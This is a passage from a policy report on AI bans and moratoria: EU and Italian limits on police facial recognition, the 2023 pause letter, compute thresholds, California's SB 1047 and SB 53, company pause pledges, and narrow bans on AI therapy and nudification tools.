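| National choice | None | Live use stays illegal unless a country passes a law allowing some or all of the exceptions |

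Parliament won some concessions. The final list leaves out computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, which the Council had included. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, police may look only for "a person suspected of having committed a criminal offence", whereas the Council's wording did not require suspicion. In an emergency, police have 24 hours to request authorisation, rather than the 48 the Council proposed.

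The Council's draft required a judge to authorise each live search, while the final Act accepts either a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding (European Commission, *Recital 35*). Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in an emergency they can register it afterwards.

The national choice matters because the ban on live facial recognition by police would take full effect in any country that had not passed a law allowing exceptions. Maggiore and colleagues were therefore wrong about this use when they wrote in January 2025 that governments would have the power to track citizens in public "in a matter of days". The February 2020 draft had also left the decision to member states, but without a ban as the default.

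The national security exemption is harder to assess because activities that fall under it are outside the Act entirely. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over it was "one of the toughest and we lost it". Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the EU's highest court reads national security exceptions narrowly and has not let private companies escape EU law by helping with security work. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer, said that not everything the Act exempts is legal, since national constitutions still protect people's rights. The EU treaties already leave national security to the member states, so some exemption was probably inevitable, but it did not have to be broad enough for a police force to invoke at a demonstration.

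### A search of station video the next day

Suppose a man robs a passenger at a railway station on Monday evening. On Tuesday a detective takes an image of the robber's face from the station's video and wants to compare it with a database of police photographs.

Under Parliament's text, the search would have been illegal even with a judge's permission. The text allowed such searches only for serious crimes in Article 83(1) of an EU treaty, which lists areas of cross-border crime such as terrorism, human trafficking, drug trafficking and money laundering. Neither robbery nor murder is on the list. The detective could have run the search with a judge's permission if the man had belonged to a terrorist cell.

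The ban in the final Act does not apply, because the video is a day old. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the conditions for searching recordings. Police looking for a suspect or a convicted person need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. But they do not need it for the "initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts" linked to the offence. A video of the robbery presumably qualifies, so the detective can search without authorisation.

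If the software names the man, the detective would need authorisation to search a week of video from other stations to see where he went, because the police would then be looking for a known suspect. They may not search without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person, and they may not take a decision that harms somebody based solely on a match.

Article 5 would cover the use of live cameras at the station entrance on Wednesday to find the same man. That use would be illegal unless the country had passed a law allowing it, a court or independent authority had approved it, and the robbery was armed or organised and carried a maximum sentence of at least four years.

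Parliament's list of crimes was poorly drafted for this purpose, and governments could reasonably object to a rule that barred police from searching recordings for a murderer but let them search for a money launderer. A better list would not have settled the argument, because the Council opposed any ban on searching recordings and asked only that police notify regulators that they were using such a system.

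The rule on recordings also became broader after the deal. Henning reported that police would be able to search for people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", and Parliament's announcement used the same phrase. Article 26 refers only to "a criminal offence", which extends the rule to minor offences such as shoplifting. Experts from the three institutions were still writing the detailed text in the weeks after the political agreement, so they probably removed "serious".

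Parliament's ban counts as weakened because the final text exempts criminal investigations, a large part of what it was meant to stop. The Commission's 2021 ban counts as enacted because its core survived and the list of crimes that qualify for an exemption got shorter. The Act automatically halts live biometric identification by police in every country that does not opt out, which is more than most American cities have achieved, although Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) has the subtitle "Much ado about nothing?"

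### Since February 2025

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission approved the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. The first prominent dispute began in March, when Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway.

Civil liberties groups argued that this broke Article 5, because police could send in pictures during a march and receive names almost at once. But if searching with a still picture counts as searching a recording, the article does not apply. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, to stop police from evading the ban by waiting a moment, but sets no limit in minutes. Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest in June, and police later said they would not take action against those who attended,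 so the march did not produce a ruling on where live identification ends.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It adds bans on AI tools for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to Article 5 but leaves the wording on facial recognition unchanged. It also postpones the conditions for searches of recordings from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and public authorities with older systems have until August 2030 to comply. Legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

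This delay affects the detective's search on Tuesday, because until December 2027 the Act does not require authorisation even to trace a known suspect through a week of recordings. National law and the EU's directive on police data still apply. In the 2023 compromise, Parliament gave up its ban on most searches of recordings in return for these conditions.

### Italy's moratorium

Italy adopted a national moratorium in December 2021, while the EU institutions were still negotiating. It barred public authorities and private companies from installing or using video surveillance with facial recognition in public places and places open to the public. The moratorium was to last until parliament passed a general law on the subject or until 31 December 2023, whichever came first, so lawmakers could let it expire without passing any law.

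Under the main exemption, police could install and use the systems to prevent and prosecute crimes if the data protection authority approved, and courts and prosecutors did not need its approval for their judicial work. According to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition of Italian campaign groups, those the moratorium stopped outright were people such as cinema or supermarket owners.

In November 2022, Italy's data protection authority enforced the country's moratorium by telling two municipalities, one of them Lecce, to stop experimenting with facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Italy to limit face biometrics systems use nationwide to police*. Municipalities could still use the technology in criminal investigations, but only under a security pact with the central government, which Lecce did not appear to have.

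Italy's interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, proposed more facial recognition in Rome, Milan and Naples in the spring of 2023. Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst opposition’s concerns* reports that Filippo Sensi, of the opposition Democratic Party, replied that the moratorium prohibited it until the end of the year and that he would fight to turn the moratorium into a ban. Sensi overstated the law, because police could still use the technology with the authority's approval. Parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2025 instead of making it permanent.

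The need for approval had some effect on the police. *Privacy watchdog halted facial recognition at Rome's Olympic Stadium* (Rijtano, 2026) reports that in May 2025 the authority asked the interior ministry to suspend the stadium's facial recognition system, which had been operating without an adequate legal basis. It is unclear how many other systems police use. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali said officials had repeatedly cited state secrecy to refuse its requests for information.

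In early 2026 parliament extended the moratorium again, to 31 December 2027. Riccardo Magi of the small liberal party +Europa proposed the extension as an amendment to a decree that postpones many unrelated deadlines. Such amendments take effect the day after publication, according to the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Testo coordinato Decreto Milleproroghe 2026* (2026). The moratorium had expired on 31 December 2025 and parliament approved the extension only weeks before mid-March, so it seems to have lapsed for about two months. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali still wanted a total ban but welcomed the extension as a minimum level of protection.

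Meanwhile the government was preparing to use the exceptions in the AI Act. On 10 June 2026 its cabinet gave preliminary approval to a decree on police use of AI, and on 4 August it gave final approval. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, police could use live identification to prevent specific threats and to search for missing people or victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation. A public prosecutor would have to authorise each use and name the area and the people sought. Each authorisation would last up to 15 days and could be renewed once. The decree does not seem to cover live searches for criminal suspects, which the AI Act also allows.

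Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, but they also direct police investigations, so their approval is less of an outside check than a judge's would be. Piantedosi promised "no Big Brother" and no mass collection of files on citizens. Padella (2026) questioned that assurance in *AI Act all'italiana*, objecting that the decree allowed police to build facial databases of everyone attending a public event.

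Protests in July made one part of the text stricter. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that police who search recordings would have to ask a prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of switching the system on, half the time the AI Act allows.

The data protection authority approved the draft on condition that the government narrow another clause, which requires police to delete data from unauthorised live identification unless it was "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". The authority wanted the law to define that exception, because police might otherwise keep images from an illegal search by citing another power. The government answered with a general reference to an existing decree on police data.

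That dispute reportedly helped delay the decree, which the government had not published by September 2026. Publication would not obviously end the moratorium early, because the decree covers the police and the moratorium lasts until there is a general law. A supermarket in Milan would still have to wait for that law or for the end of 2027.

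## The six-month pause letter and its aftermath, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 language model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training stronger models for at least six months. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its president, Max Tegmark, had earlier proposed a limited ban on small autonomous weapons. Unlike the facial recognition bans, the letter had to describe systems that nobody had built yet.

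### What the letter left open

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments should "institute a moratorium". Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols meant to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

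The letter did not say how to measure a system's power. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work it cited, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the model's size or the amount of computation used to train it, so even with an agreed measure, a rival could not have compared its own plans with GPT-4. A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of computation, but gave no number.

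The letter also did not name anyone to verify the pause. It set a minimum of six months but no maximum and no condition for lifting the pause. It called for safety protocols to be written during the pause but did not require them before training resumed, so a lab could have restarted in September without any. The institute conceded in its answers to questions that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

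A drafter could have settled two of these points in one sentence: "No developer may use more than 3 × 10^25 operations to train a model before 1 October 2023." Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so this limit would have stopped any much larger training run. But it would not have settled who was to inspect the computers.

### Signatories and critics

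More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported the letter, and 27,565 had by early May. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers who had advised on the text, as well as Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, and a few researchers at Google DeepMind also signed. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. The institute admitted that pranksters had added some false names early on.

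The pause letter's best argument quoted OpenAI, which had written that at some point the most advanced developers might need to agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The letter added, "That point is now." The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, also thought the labs would privately welcome a pause but feared falling behind one another, which a joint commitment would prevent.

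Four researchers whose paper the letter cited, including Mitchell, objected that it directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. Joanna Bryson, a professor of AI and ethics in Berlin, wanted safe products rather than an arbitrary slowdown. She complained that the letter ignored the EU's AI Act, which was already well advanced, according to VentureBeat's *Open letter calling for AI pause shines light on fierce debate*.

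Some of the people most frightened of AI refused to sign the letter because they thought six months was far too short. They wanted a worldwide halt with no end date and no exemption for governments or armies.

Belrose (2023) argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that even a successful pause would do harm. Safety research needs capable models to experiment on, and without them it could drift into speculation that nobody can disprove. Belrose also thought the machinery needed to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. This concern applies more to an indefinite halt than to the six months the letter requested. During a short halt, however, chip makers and algorithm designers could keep working, so progress might jump once training resumed.

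Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). OpenAI may therefore have complied with part of the request without agreeing to it.

### The next six months

Google did not pause, and by June 2023 its DeepMind unit was developing Gemini, according to The Decoder (2023). Epoch AI estimates that the largest version took 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice GPT-4's total, so training it would have violated a pause based on computation. In September, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. By then, Musk had launched his own AI company.

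No government imposed the fallback moratorium either. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that "No new laws have passed." By then the institute was asking for a register of large computing facilities, audits, and licences that developers would get only by proving their systems safe. Axios noted a similar shift in Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, who now spoke of "slowing down" AI and hoped for progress at a British summit that November.

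The letter counts as abandoned, but it is poor evidence about drafting. Musk said in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing one (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). The letter did rather well by that measure, but Reid Hoffman, co-founder of a rival AI company, told Axios that it had reduced the signatories' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

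### Why lawmakers turned to computation

The institute's idea of a compute threshold soon appeared in regulation, but not as a trigger for a halt. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the EU's threshold remains in force.

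*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains the appeal of compute thresholds. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing trade secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A test of dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk, but it comes too late for a law meant to stop training.

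However, Heim and Koessler recommended thresholds as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. They would accept precautionary restrictions based solely on computation, provided a regulator could remove them once they proved unnecessary. The threshold for a moratorium on training has to be much more accurate than one for reporting, because setting it too low would prevent harmless models from being built rather than just add paperwork for some of them.

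People who want such a moratorium also disagree about what the limit should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would make training illegal above a set amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### How to reach 10^26, and how to stay below it

The usual estimate for a language model multiplies two numbers by six:

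> training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. European Commission guidelines use a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens as an example, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Training it takes about 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion operations, or 7.5 × 10^22, far below either threshold. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold.

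An inspector who does not know those numbers can count chips instead. By Heim and Koessler's figures, one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for training in 2023, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At an average of 40% of full speed, 50,000 A100s would need about six months to reach 10^26 operations.

Biden's compute threshold covered no known model when it was set. GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model above the threshold was Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

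Better algorithms also undermine the threshold. Suppose they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A year after the trillion-parameter model, another company could match it with 3.4 × 10^25 operations, and after two years with 1.1 × 10^25. The law would apply to the first company but not the second, although their models would be equally capable. To keep covering such models, lawmakers would have to divide the threshold by three every year.

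A threefold gain is near the low end of the estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives three to sixty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests caution about all of these estimates, because many of the measured gains may come from larger training runs rather than a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a company that cannot afford a large run may benefit less than the average.

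Models on opposite sides of a training-compute threshold can have nearly the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into one scale of ability, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 and its Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26. The difference equals about a month of progress among the leading models as a group. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold, and that training Opus took 1.5 × 10^26, above it. Both estimates are rough, and the one for Opus is explicitly speculative. Training also doesn't fully explain the close scores, because Sonnet could use four times as many tokens as Opus to think before answering.

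Training-compute thresholds do not count the computation a model uses after training to work out its answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or tries many times. A developer can also stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or building on an existing one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

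Drafters can close some of these gaps. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. The rule does not cover computation used for reasoning when a model responds to users.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028. A regulator that wants to cover only the leading developers would therefore raise the threshold, while one concerned about a fixed level of danger would lower it.

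### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which would have imposed duties on developers of models above the 10^26 threshold. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. The first draft also barred them from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, which made it a conditional ban on individual models rather than a moratorium on the whole field.

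Developers who publish their models for anyone to download saw that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control, and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, an Assembly committee made larger cuts. It removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and criminal liability for lying to the state, and stopped the attorney general from seeking fines before a harm had happened or was imminent.

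| | SB 1047, first draft | SB 1047, as vetoed | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| When a developer must hold back | Before training, if an unreasonable risk remains | Before release, if an unreasonable risk remains | Never |
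| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives, with unclear limits | Only what the developer controls | No duty |
| Main public duty | Certify safety to a new state agency | Publish a safety plan and undergo audits | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents |

The amendments won over some critics. Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Musk supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in August that the "kill switch" requirement would deter programmers from building on open models. Wiener had already narrowed that requirement, but the change did not address the wider fear that large companies would stop publishing their models.

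Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, so it counts as abandoned. He wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and worried that it could curtail innovation.

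The point about small models is sound, as the arithmetic above shows, but it can hardly have been decisive. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and exempts even more companies from its main duties. SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty, the ban on releasing dangerous models and the compulsory audits. Judging by what he signed, Newsom objected more to the obligations than to the definition of covered models.

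New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened as a limit on releasing dangerous models. The version lawmakers passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the bar on deployment and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still publish safety plans, and must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

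### The companies' promises to pause

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published safety plan. The developer can still rewrite that plan if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Any duty to pause therefore depends on what companies have promised, and several have changed their promises.

Anthropic made the first promise of a conditional pause on 19 September 2023, three days before the letter's six months ran out. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own security measures. The company said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if they outgrew its ability to take those measures. OpenAI followed in December with a rule that only models whose risk was "high" or lower after safeguards "can be developed further". This excluded models at the top level, "critical".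 Google DeepMind wrote in May 2024 that it might "put on hold further deployment or development". That month in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

A conditional promise was easier to accept than the letter. People who thought dangerous AI was decades away could agree to it because they didn't expect the condition to be met before then, and a company could keep training in the meantime. The company that made the promise also decided whether the condition had been met.

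OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 to say that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. The new version still required OpenAI to halt development of a model at the "critical" level until it had worked out adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind had made the related argument in February that one company's security measures do much less good if others fail to match them.

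Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argues in its new policy that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weaker protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe". The company now promises to delay development in fewer circumstances, chiefly if it believes it is ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests of dangerous abilities were less conclusive than it had hoped, and that governments had been slow to act. It promised regular public reports on risk in place of the old rule.

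A more persuasive reason than competition for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause is that the condition for pausing was getting closer. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. It had activated its third safety level in May 2025, and it said that a single company might be unable to meet the security standards it had sketched for higher levels. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI models, told *TIME* the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. If he was right, Anthropic dropped the promise in the situation it was meant to address.

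Anthropic's 2023 pledge counts as reversed by the standard this report applies to laws. Definitions played little part in the reversal, since Anthropic wrote the text and needed no one else's approval. Later in 2026, its chief executive and several of his rivals asked governments to slow the whole industry, which would remove the disadvantage of stopping alone.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

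In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, only 30 words long. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public gave its "buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories as the broadest group yet to sign an open letter on AI safety. They included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures as far apart as former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Obama adviser Susan Rice.

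Unlike the 2023 letter, the new statement set conditions rather than a date for ending the halt, and it defined its target by capability rather than by comparison with an existing model. The accompanying explanation described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Nearly every company could therefore carry on as before, which may have made the statement easier to sign. But the statement offered no proxy, such as computation, for judging before training whether a model would reach that level.

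The statement does not define either of its conditions, broad consensus and public buy-in. If 80% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, readers might disagree about whether that was a broad consensus. Public buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in a legislature or an opinion poll, in one country or in all of them. Because "not lifted before" sets only a minimum, the prohibition could continue even after both conditions had been met.

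Stuart Russell, who signed again, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a demand for adequate safety measures from an industry whose leaders speak of a risk of human extinction. The proposal is a moratorium by this report's definition, though it would work as a ban as long as scientists disagreed.

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI action plan, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He also argued that, because of the first condition, a worldwide prohibition might give one government-approved institution a monopoly on the most powerful technology in existence. Scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence was safe without experimenting on something close to it, so somebody would need permission to build it. Supporters replied that a short statement was meant to show how many people shared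 a goal, and that details could follow.

A statute could address part of Ball's objection by licensing experiments in several places under outside inspection. The statement could not do this because it named no one to impose the prohibition, grant exceptions or decide when to end it. Legislators who took up the idea in 2026 had to write those provisions themselves.

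## Narrow bans that were enacted

Since 2020 lawmakers and school officials have prohibited several specific uses of AI, often with little opposition. New York State has kept facial recognition out of schools, and the EU has banned tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Illinois has banned AI therapy, with no legislator voting against the ban. California has banned chatbots in toys until 2031, and only one legislator opposed that ban on final passage.

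### Facial recognition in New York schools

In January 2020 the school district in Lockport, New York, began using facial recognition cameras to look for people on a watch list. Parents challenged the system in court, and a statewide moratorium followed that year, according to American School & University's *New York state bans use of facial recognition technology in schools* (2023). The moratorium took effect on 22 December 2020 and applied to public, private and charter schools. It covered all biometric technology, including fingerprint scanners, according to *Update on the Commissioner of Education's Determination* (Moreira and Fallon, 2023). Schools could still fingerprint job applicants and identify employees who had consented.

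The moratorium was to last until 1 July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorised the technology, whichever came later. The commissioner could not decide until another state agency had reported on twelve topics, including privacy and civil rights, according to the New York State Education Department (2023). The agency published its report in August 2023, more than a year after the earliest possible end date.

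Betty Rosa, the commissioner, issued her order on 27 September 2023. She let schools decide whether to use fingerprints and other biometrics, provided they considered privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. But she barred them from buying or using facial recognition "unless and until" a commissioner issues a new order. *American School & University* reported the order as a ban, while a trade group for security companies announced it under the title *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (Security Industry Association, 2023).

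Rosa gave two main reasons. Studies had found potentially higher rates of false matches for children, women and people of colour, among others, and there was little information about real cases where the technology had helped prevent violence. The second reason is a little awkward because the ban prevents New York schools from producing such evidence, though schools in other states can.

The state's school boards association had objected to the 2020 law, according to the Security Industry Association. By 2023 opposition was mild. The head of a Long Island school boards group told Newsday that he agreed with Rosa's decision but thought each district should make its own choices about security.

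The moratorium counts as enacted, and its lifting condition worked as intended. An agency studied the technology, and an official then allowed the less worrying parts and kept the rest banned. The rule covers only what schools buy and use, so it does not stop police from running a pupil's photograph through their own software.

### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois took about six months to ban AI therapy. Representative Bob Morgan introduced the bill on 28 January 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025). Plural Policy's *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025) shows that the House passed it on 7 April and the Senate on 22 May. The votes were unanimous, according to OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill at the start of August.

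The Illinois law prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. According to Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy*, professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping records and analysing anonymised data, but not to diagnose patients or conduct therapy. The law exempts peer support and religious counselling, as the blogger levon003 (2025) notes in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*.

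The drafters relied on an existing legal category, so they did not have to measure what a chatbot can do. The ban restricts use, and it depends on what a company offers. An app sold as an AI therapist is illegal, but a general chatbot that someone talks to about their depression is probably legal if its maker does not present it as therapy. The ban therefore does not cover what may be the most common way people turn to AI for comfort.

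An organised profession also supported the ban. Its stated aims included "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). That doesn't make the safety argument wrong, because a therapist who harms a patient can lose their licence, a penalty that can't be applied to a chatbot.

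The case against the ban is that many people cannot get a therapist. In March 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in which users' symptoms of depression fell by about half on average. The trial compared them with people on a waiting list, not with patients seeing a therapist, so it showed that the chatbot was better than no treatment. A later bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited exemption for research, which could help settle whether the ban protects patients or deprives them of treatment.

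### Tools that make sexual images of real people

In early January 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, got its chatbot Grok to edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations into X.

In 2025, Britain's Parliament voted to make it a crime to create a sexual image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. In December 2025 they also promised to outlaw "nudification" tools, which remove the clothes from people in photographs, and in January they chose to do this through the Crime and Policing Bill.

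In 2025, before the Grok images appeared, California enacted AB 621, which lets victims sue anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the distribution of such images. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*, the law makes companies that advertise nudification apps liable.

The EU went further by banning the tools. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act did not include the ban. The Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the timing suggests that they were responding to the Grok images. The amendments became law in July, and the ban applies from 2 December 2026.

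The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The ban excludes cartoons, some medical uses, and changes to an existing picture that don't make it more explicit. Police and safety testers have a defence under the clause on child sexual abuse material.

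A company breaks the law by supplying a system if the system is meant for making such images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the law only by making such images on purpose.

Suppose one company sells an app for undressing people in photographs, and another sells a general image generator. The app is illegal whatever its safeguards, but the generator is legal if its filters reliably block such requests and the company fixes them when users find ways around them. A user who still gets past the filters breaks the law, but the company does not. The company also breaks the law if it removes the filters.

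Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called this "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority, who said it was "not a strict prohibition" because it concerned the systems' purpose and use, not the technology. McNamara is right about dedicated apps, and Berdaï is right about general image generators. The regulation's recitals add that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images, so it expressly does not limit capability.

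Critics mostly wanted the ban to cover more. Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, told Soares that some Muslim women would feel seriously violated by a fake picture of themselves without a hijab, even though it shows nothing sexual. Semenzin also objected that victims might have to prove they had not consented. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament, expected the ban to cost most AI companies very little because they already blocked such images.

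The ban was also part of a package that industry wanted. The same regulation postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, so anyone who wanted that delay had a reason not to hold up the bill. The Parliament adopted its position in March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, but that vote covered the whole package.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement may start slowly. Soares found that only eight member states had named an authority to enforce the AI Act by June, and Berdaï said Luxembourg's authority could not act under the AI Act until the country passed its own law.

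### California's chatbot and toy bills

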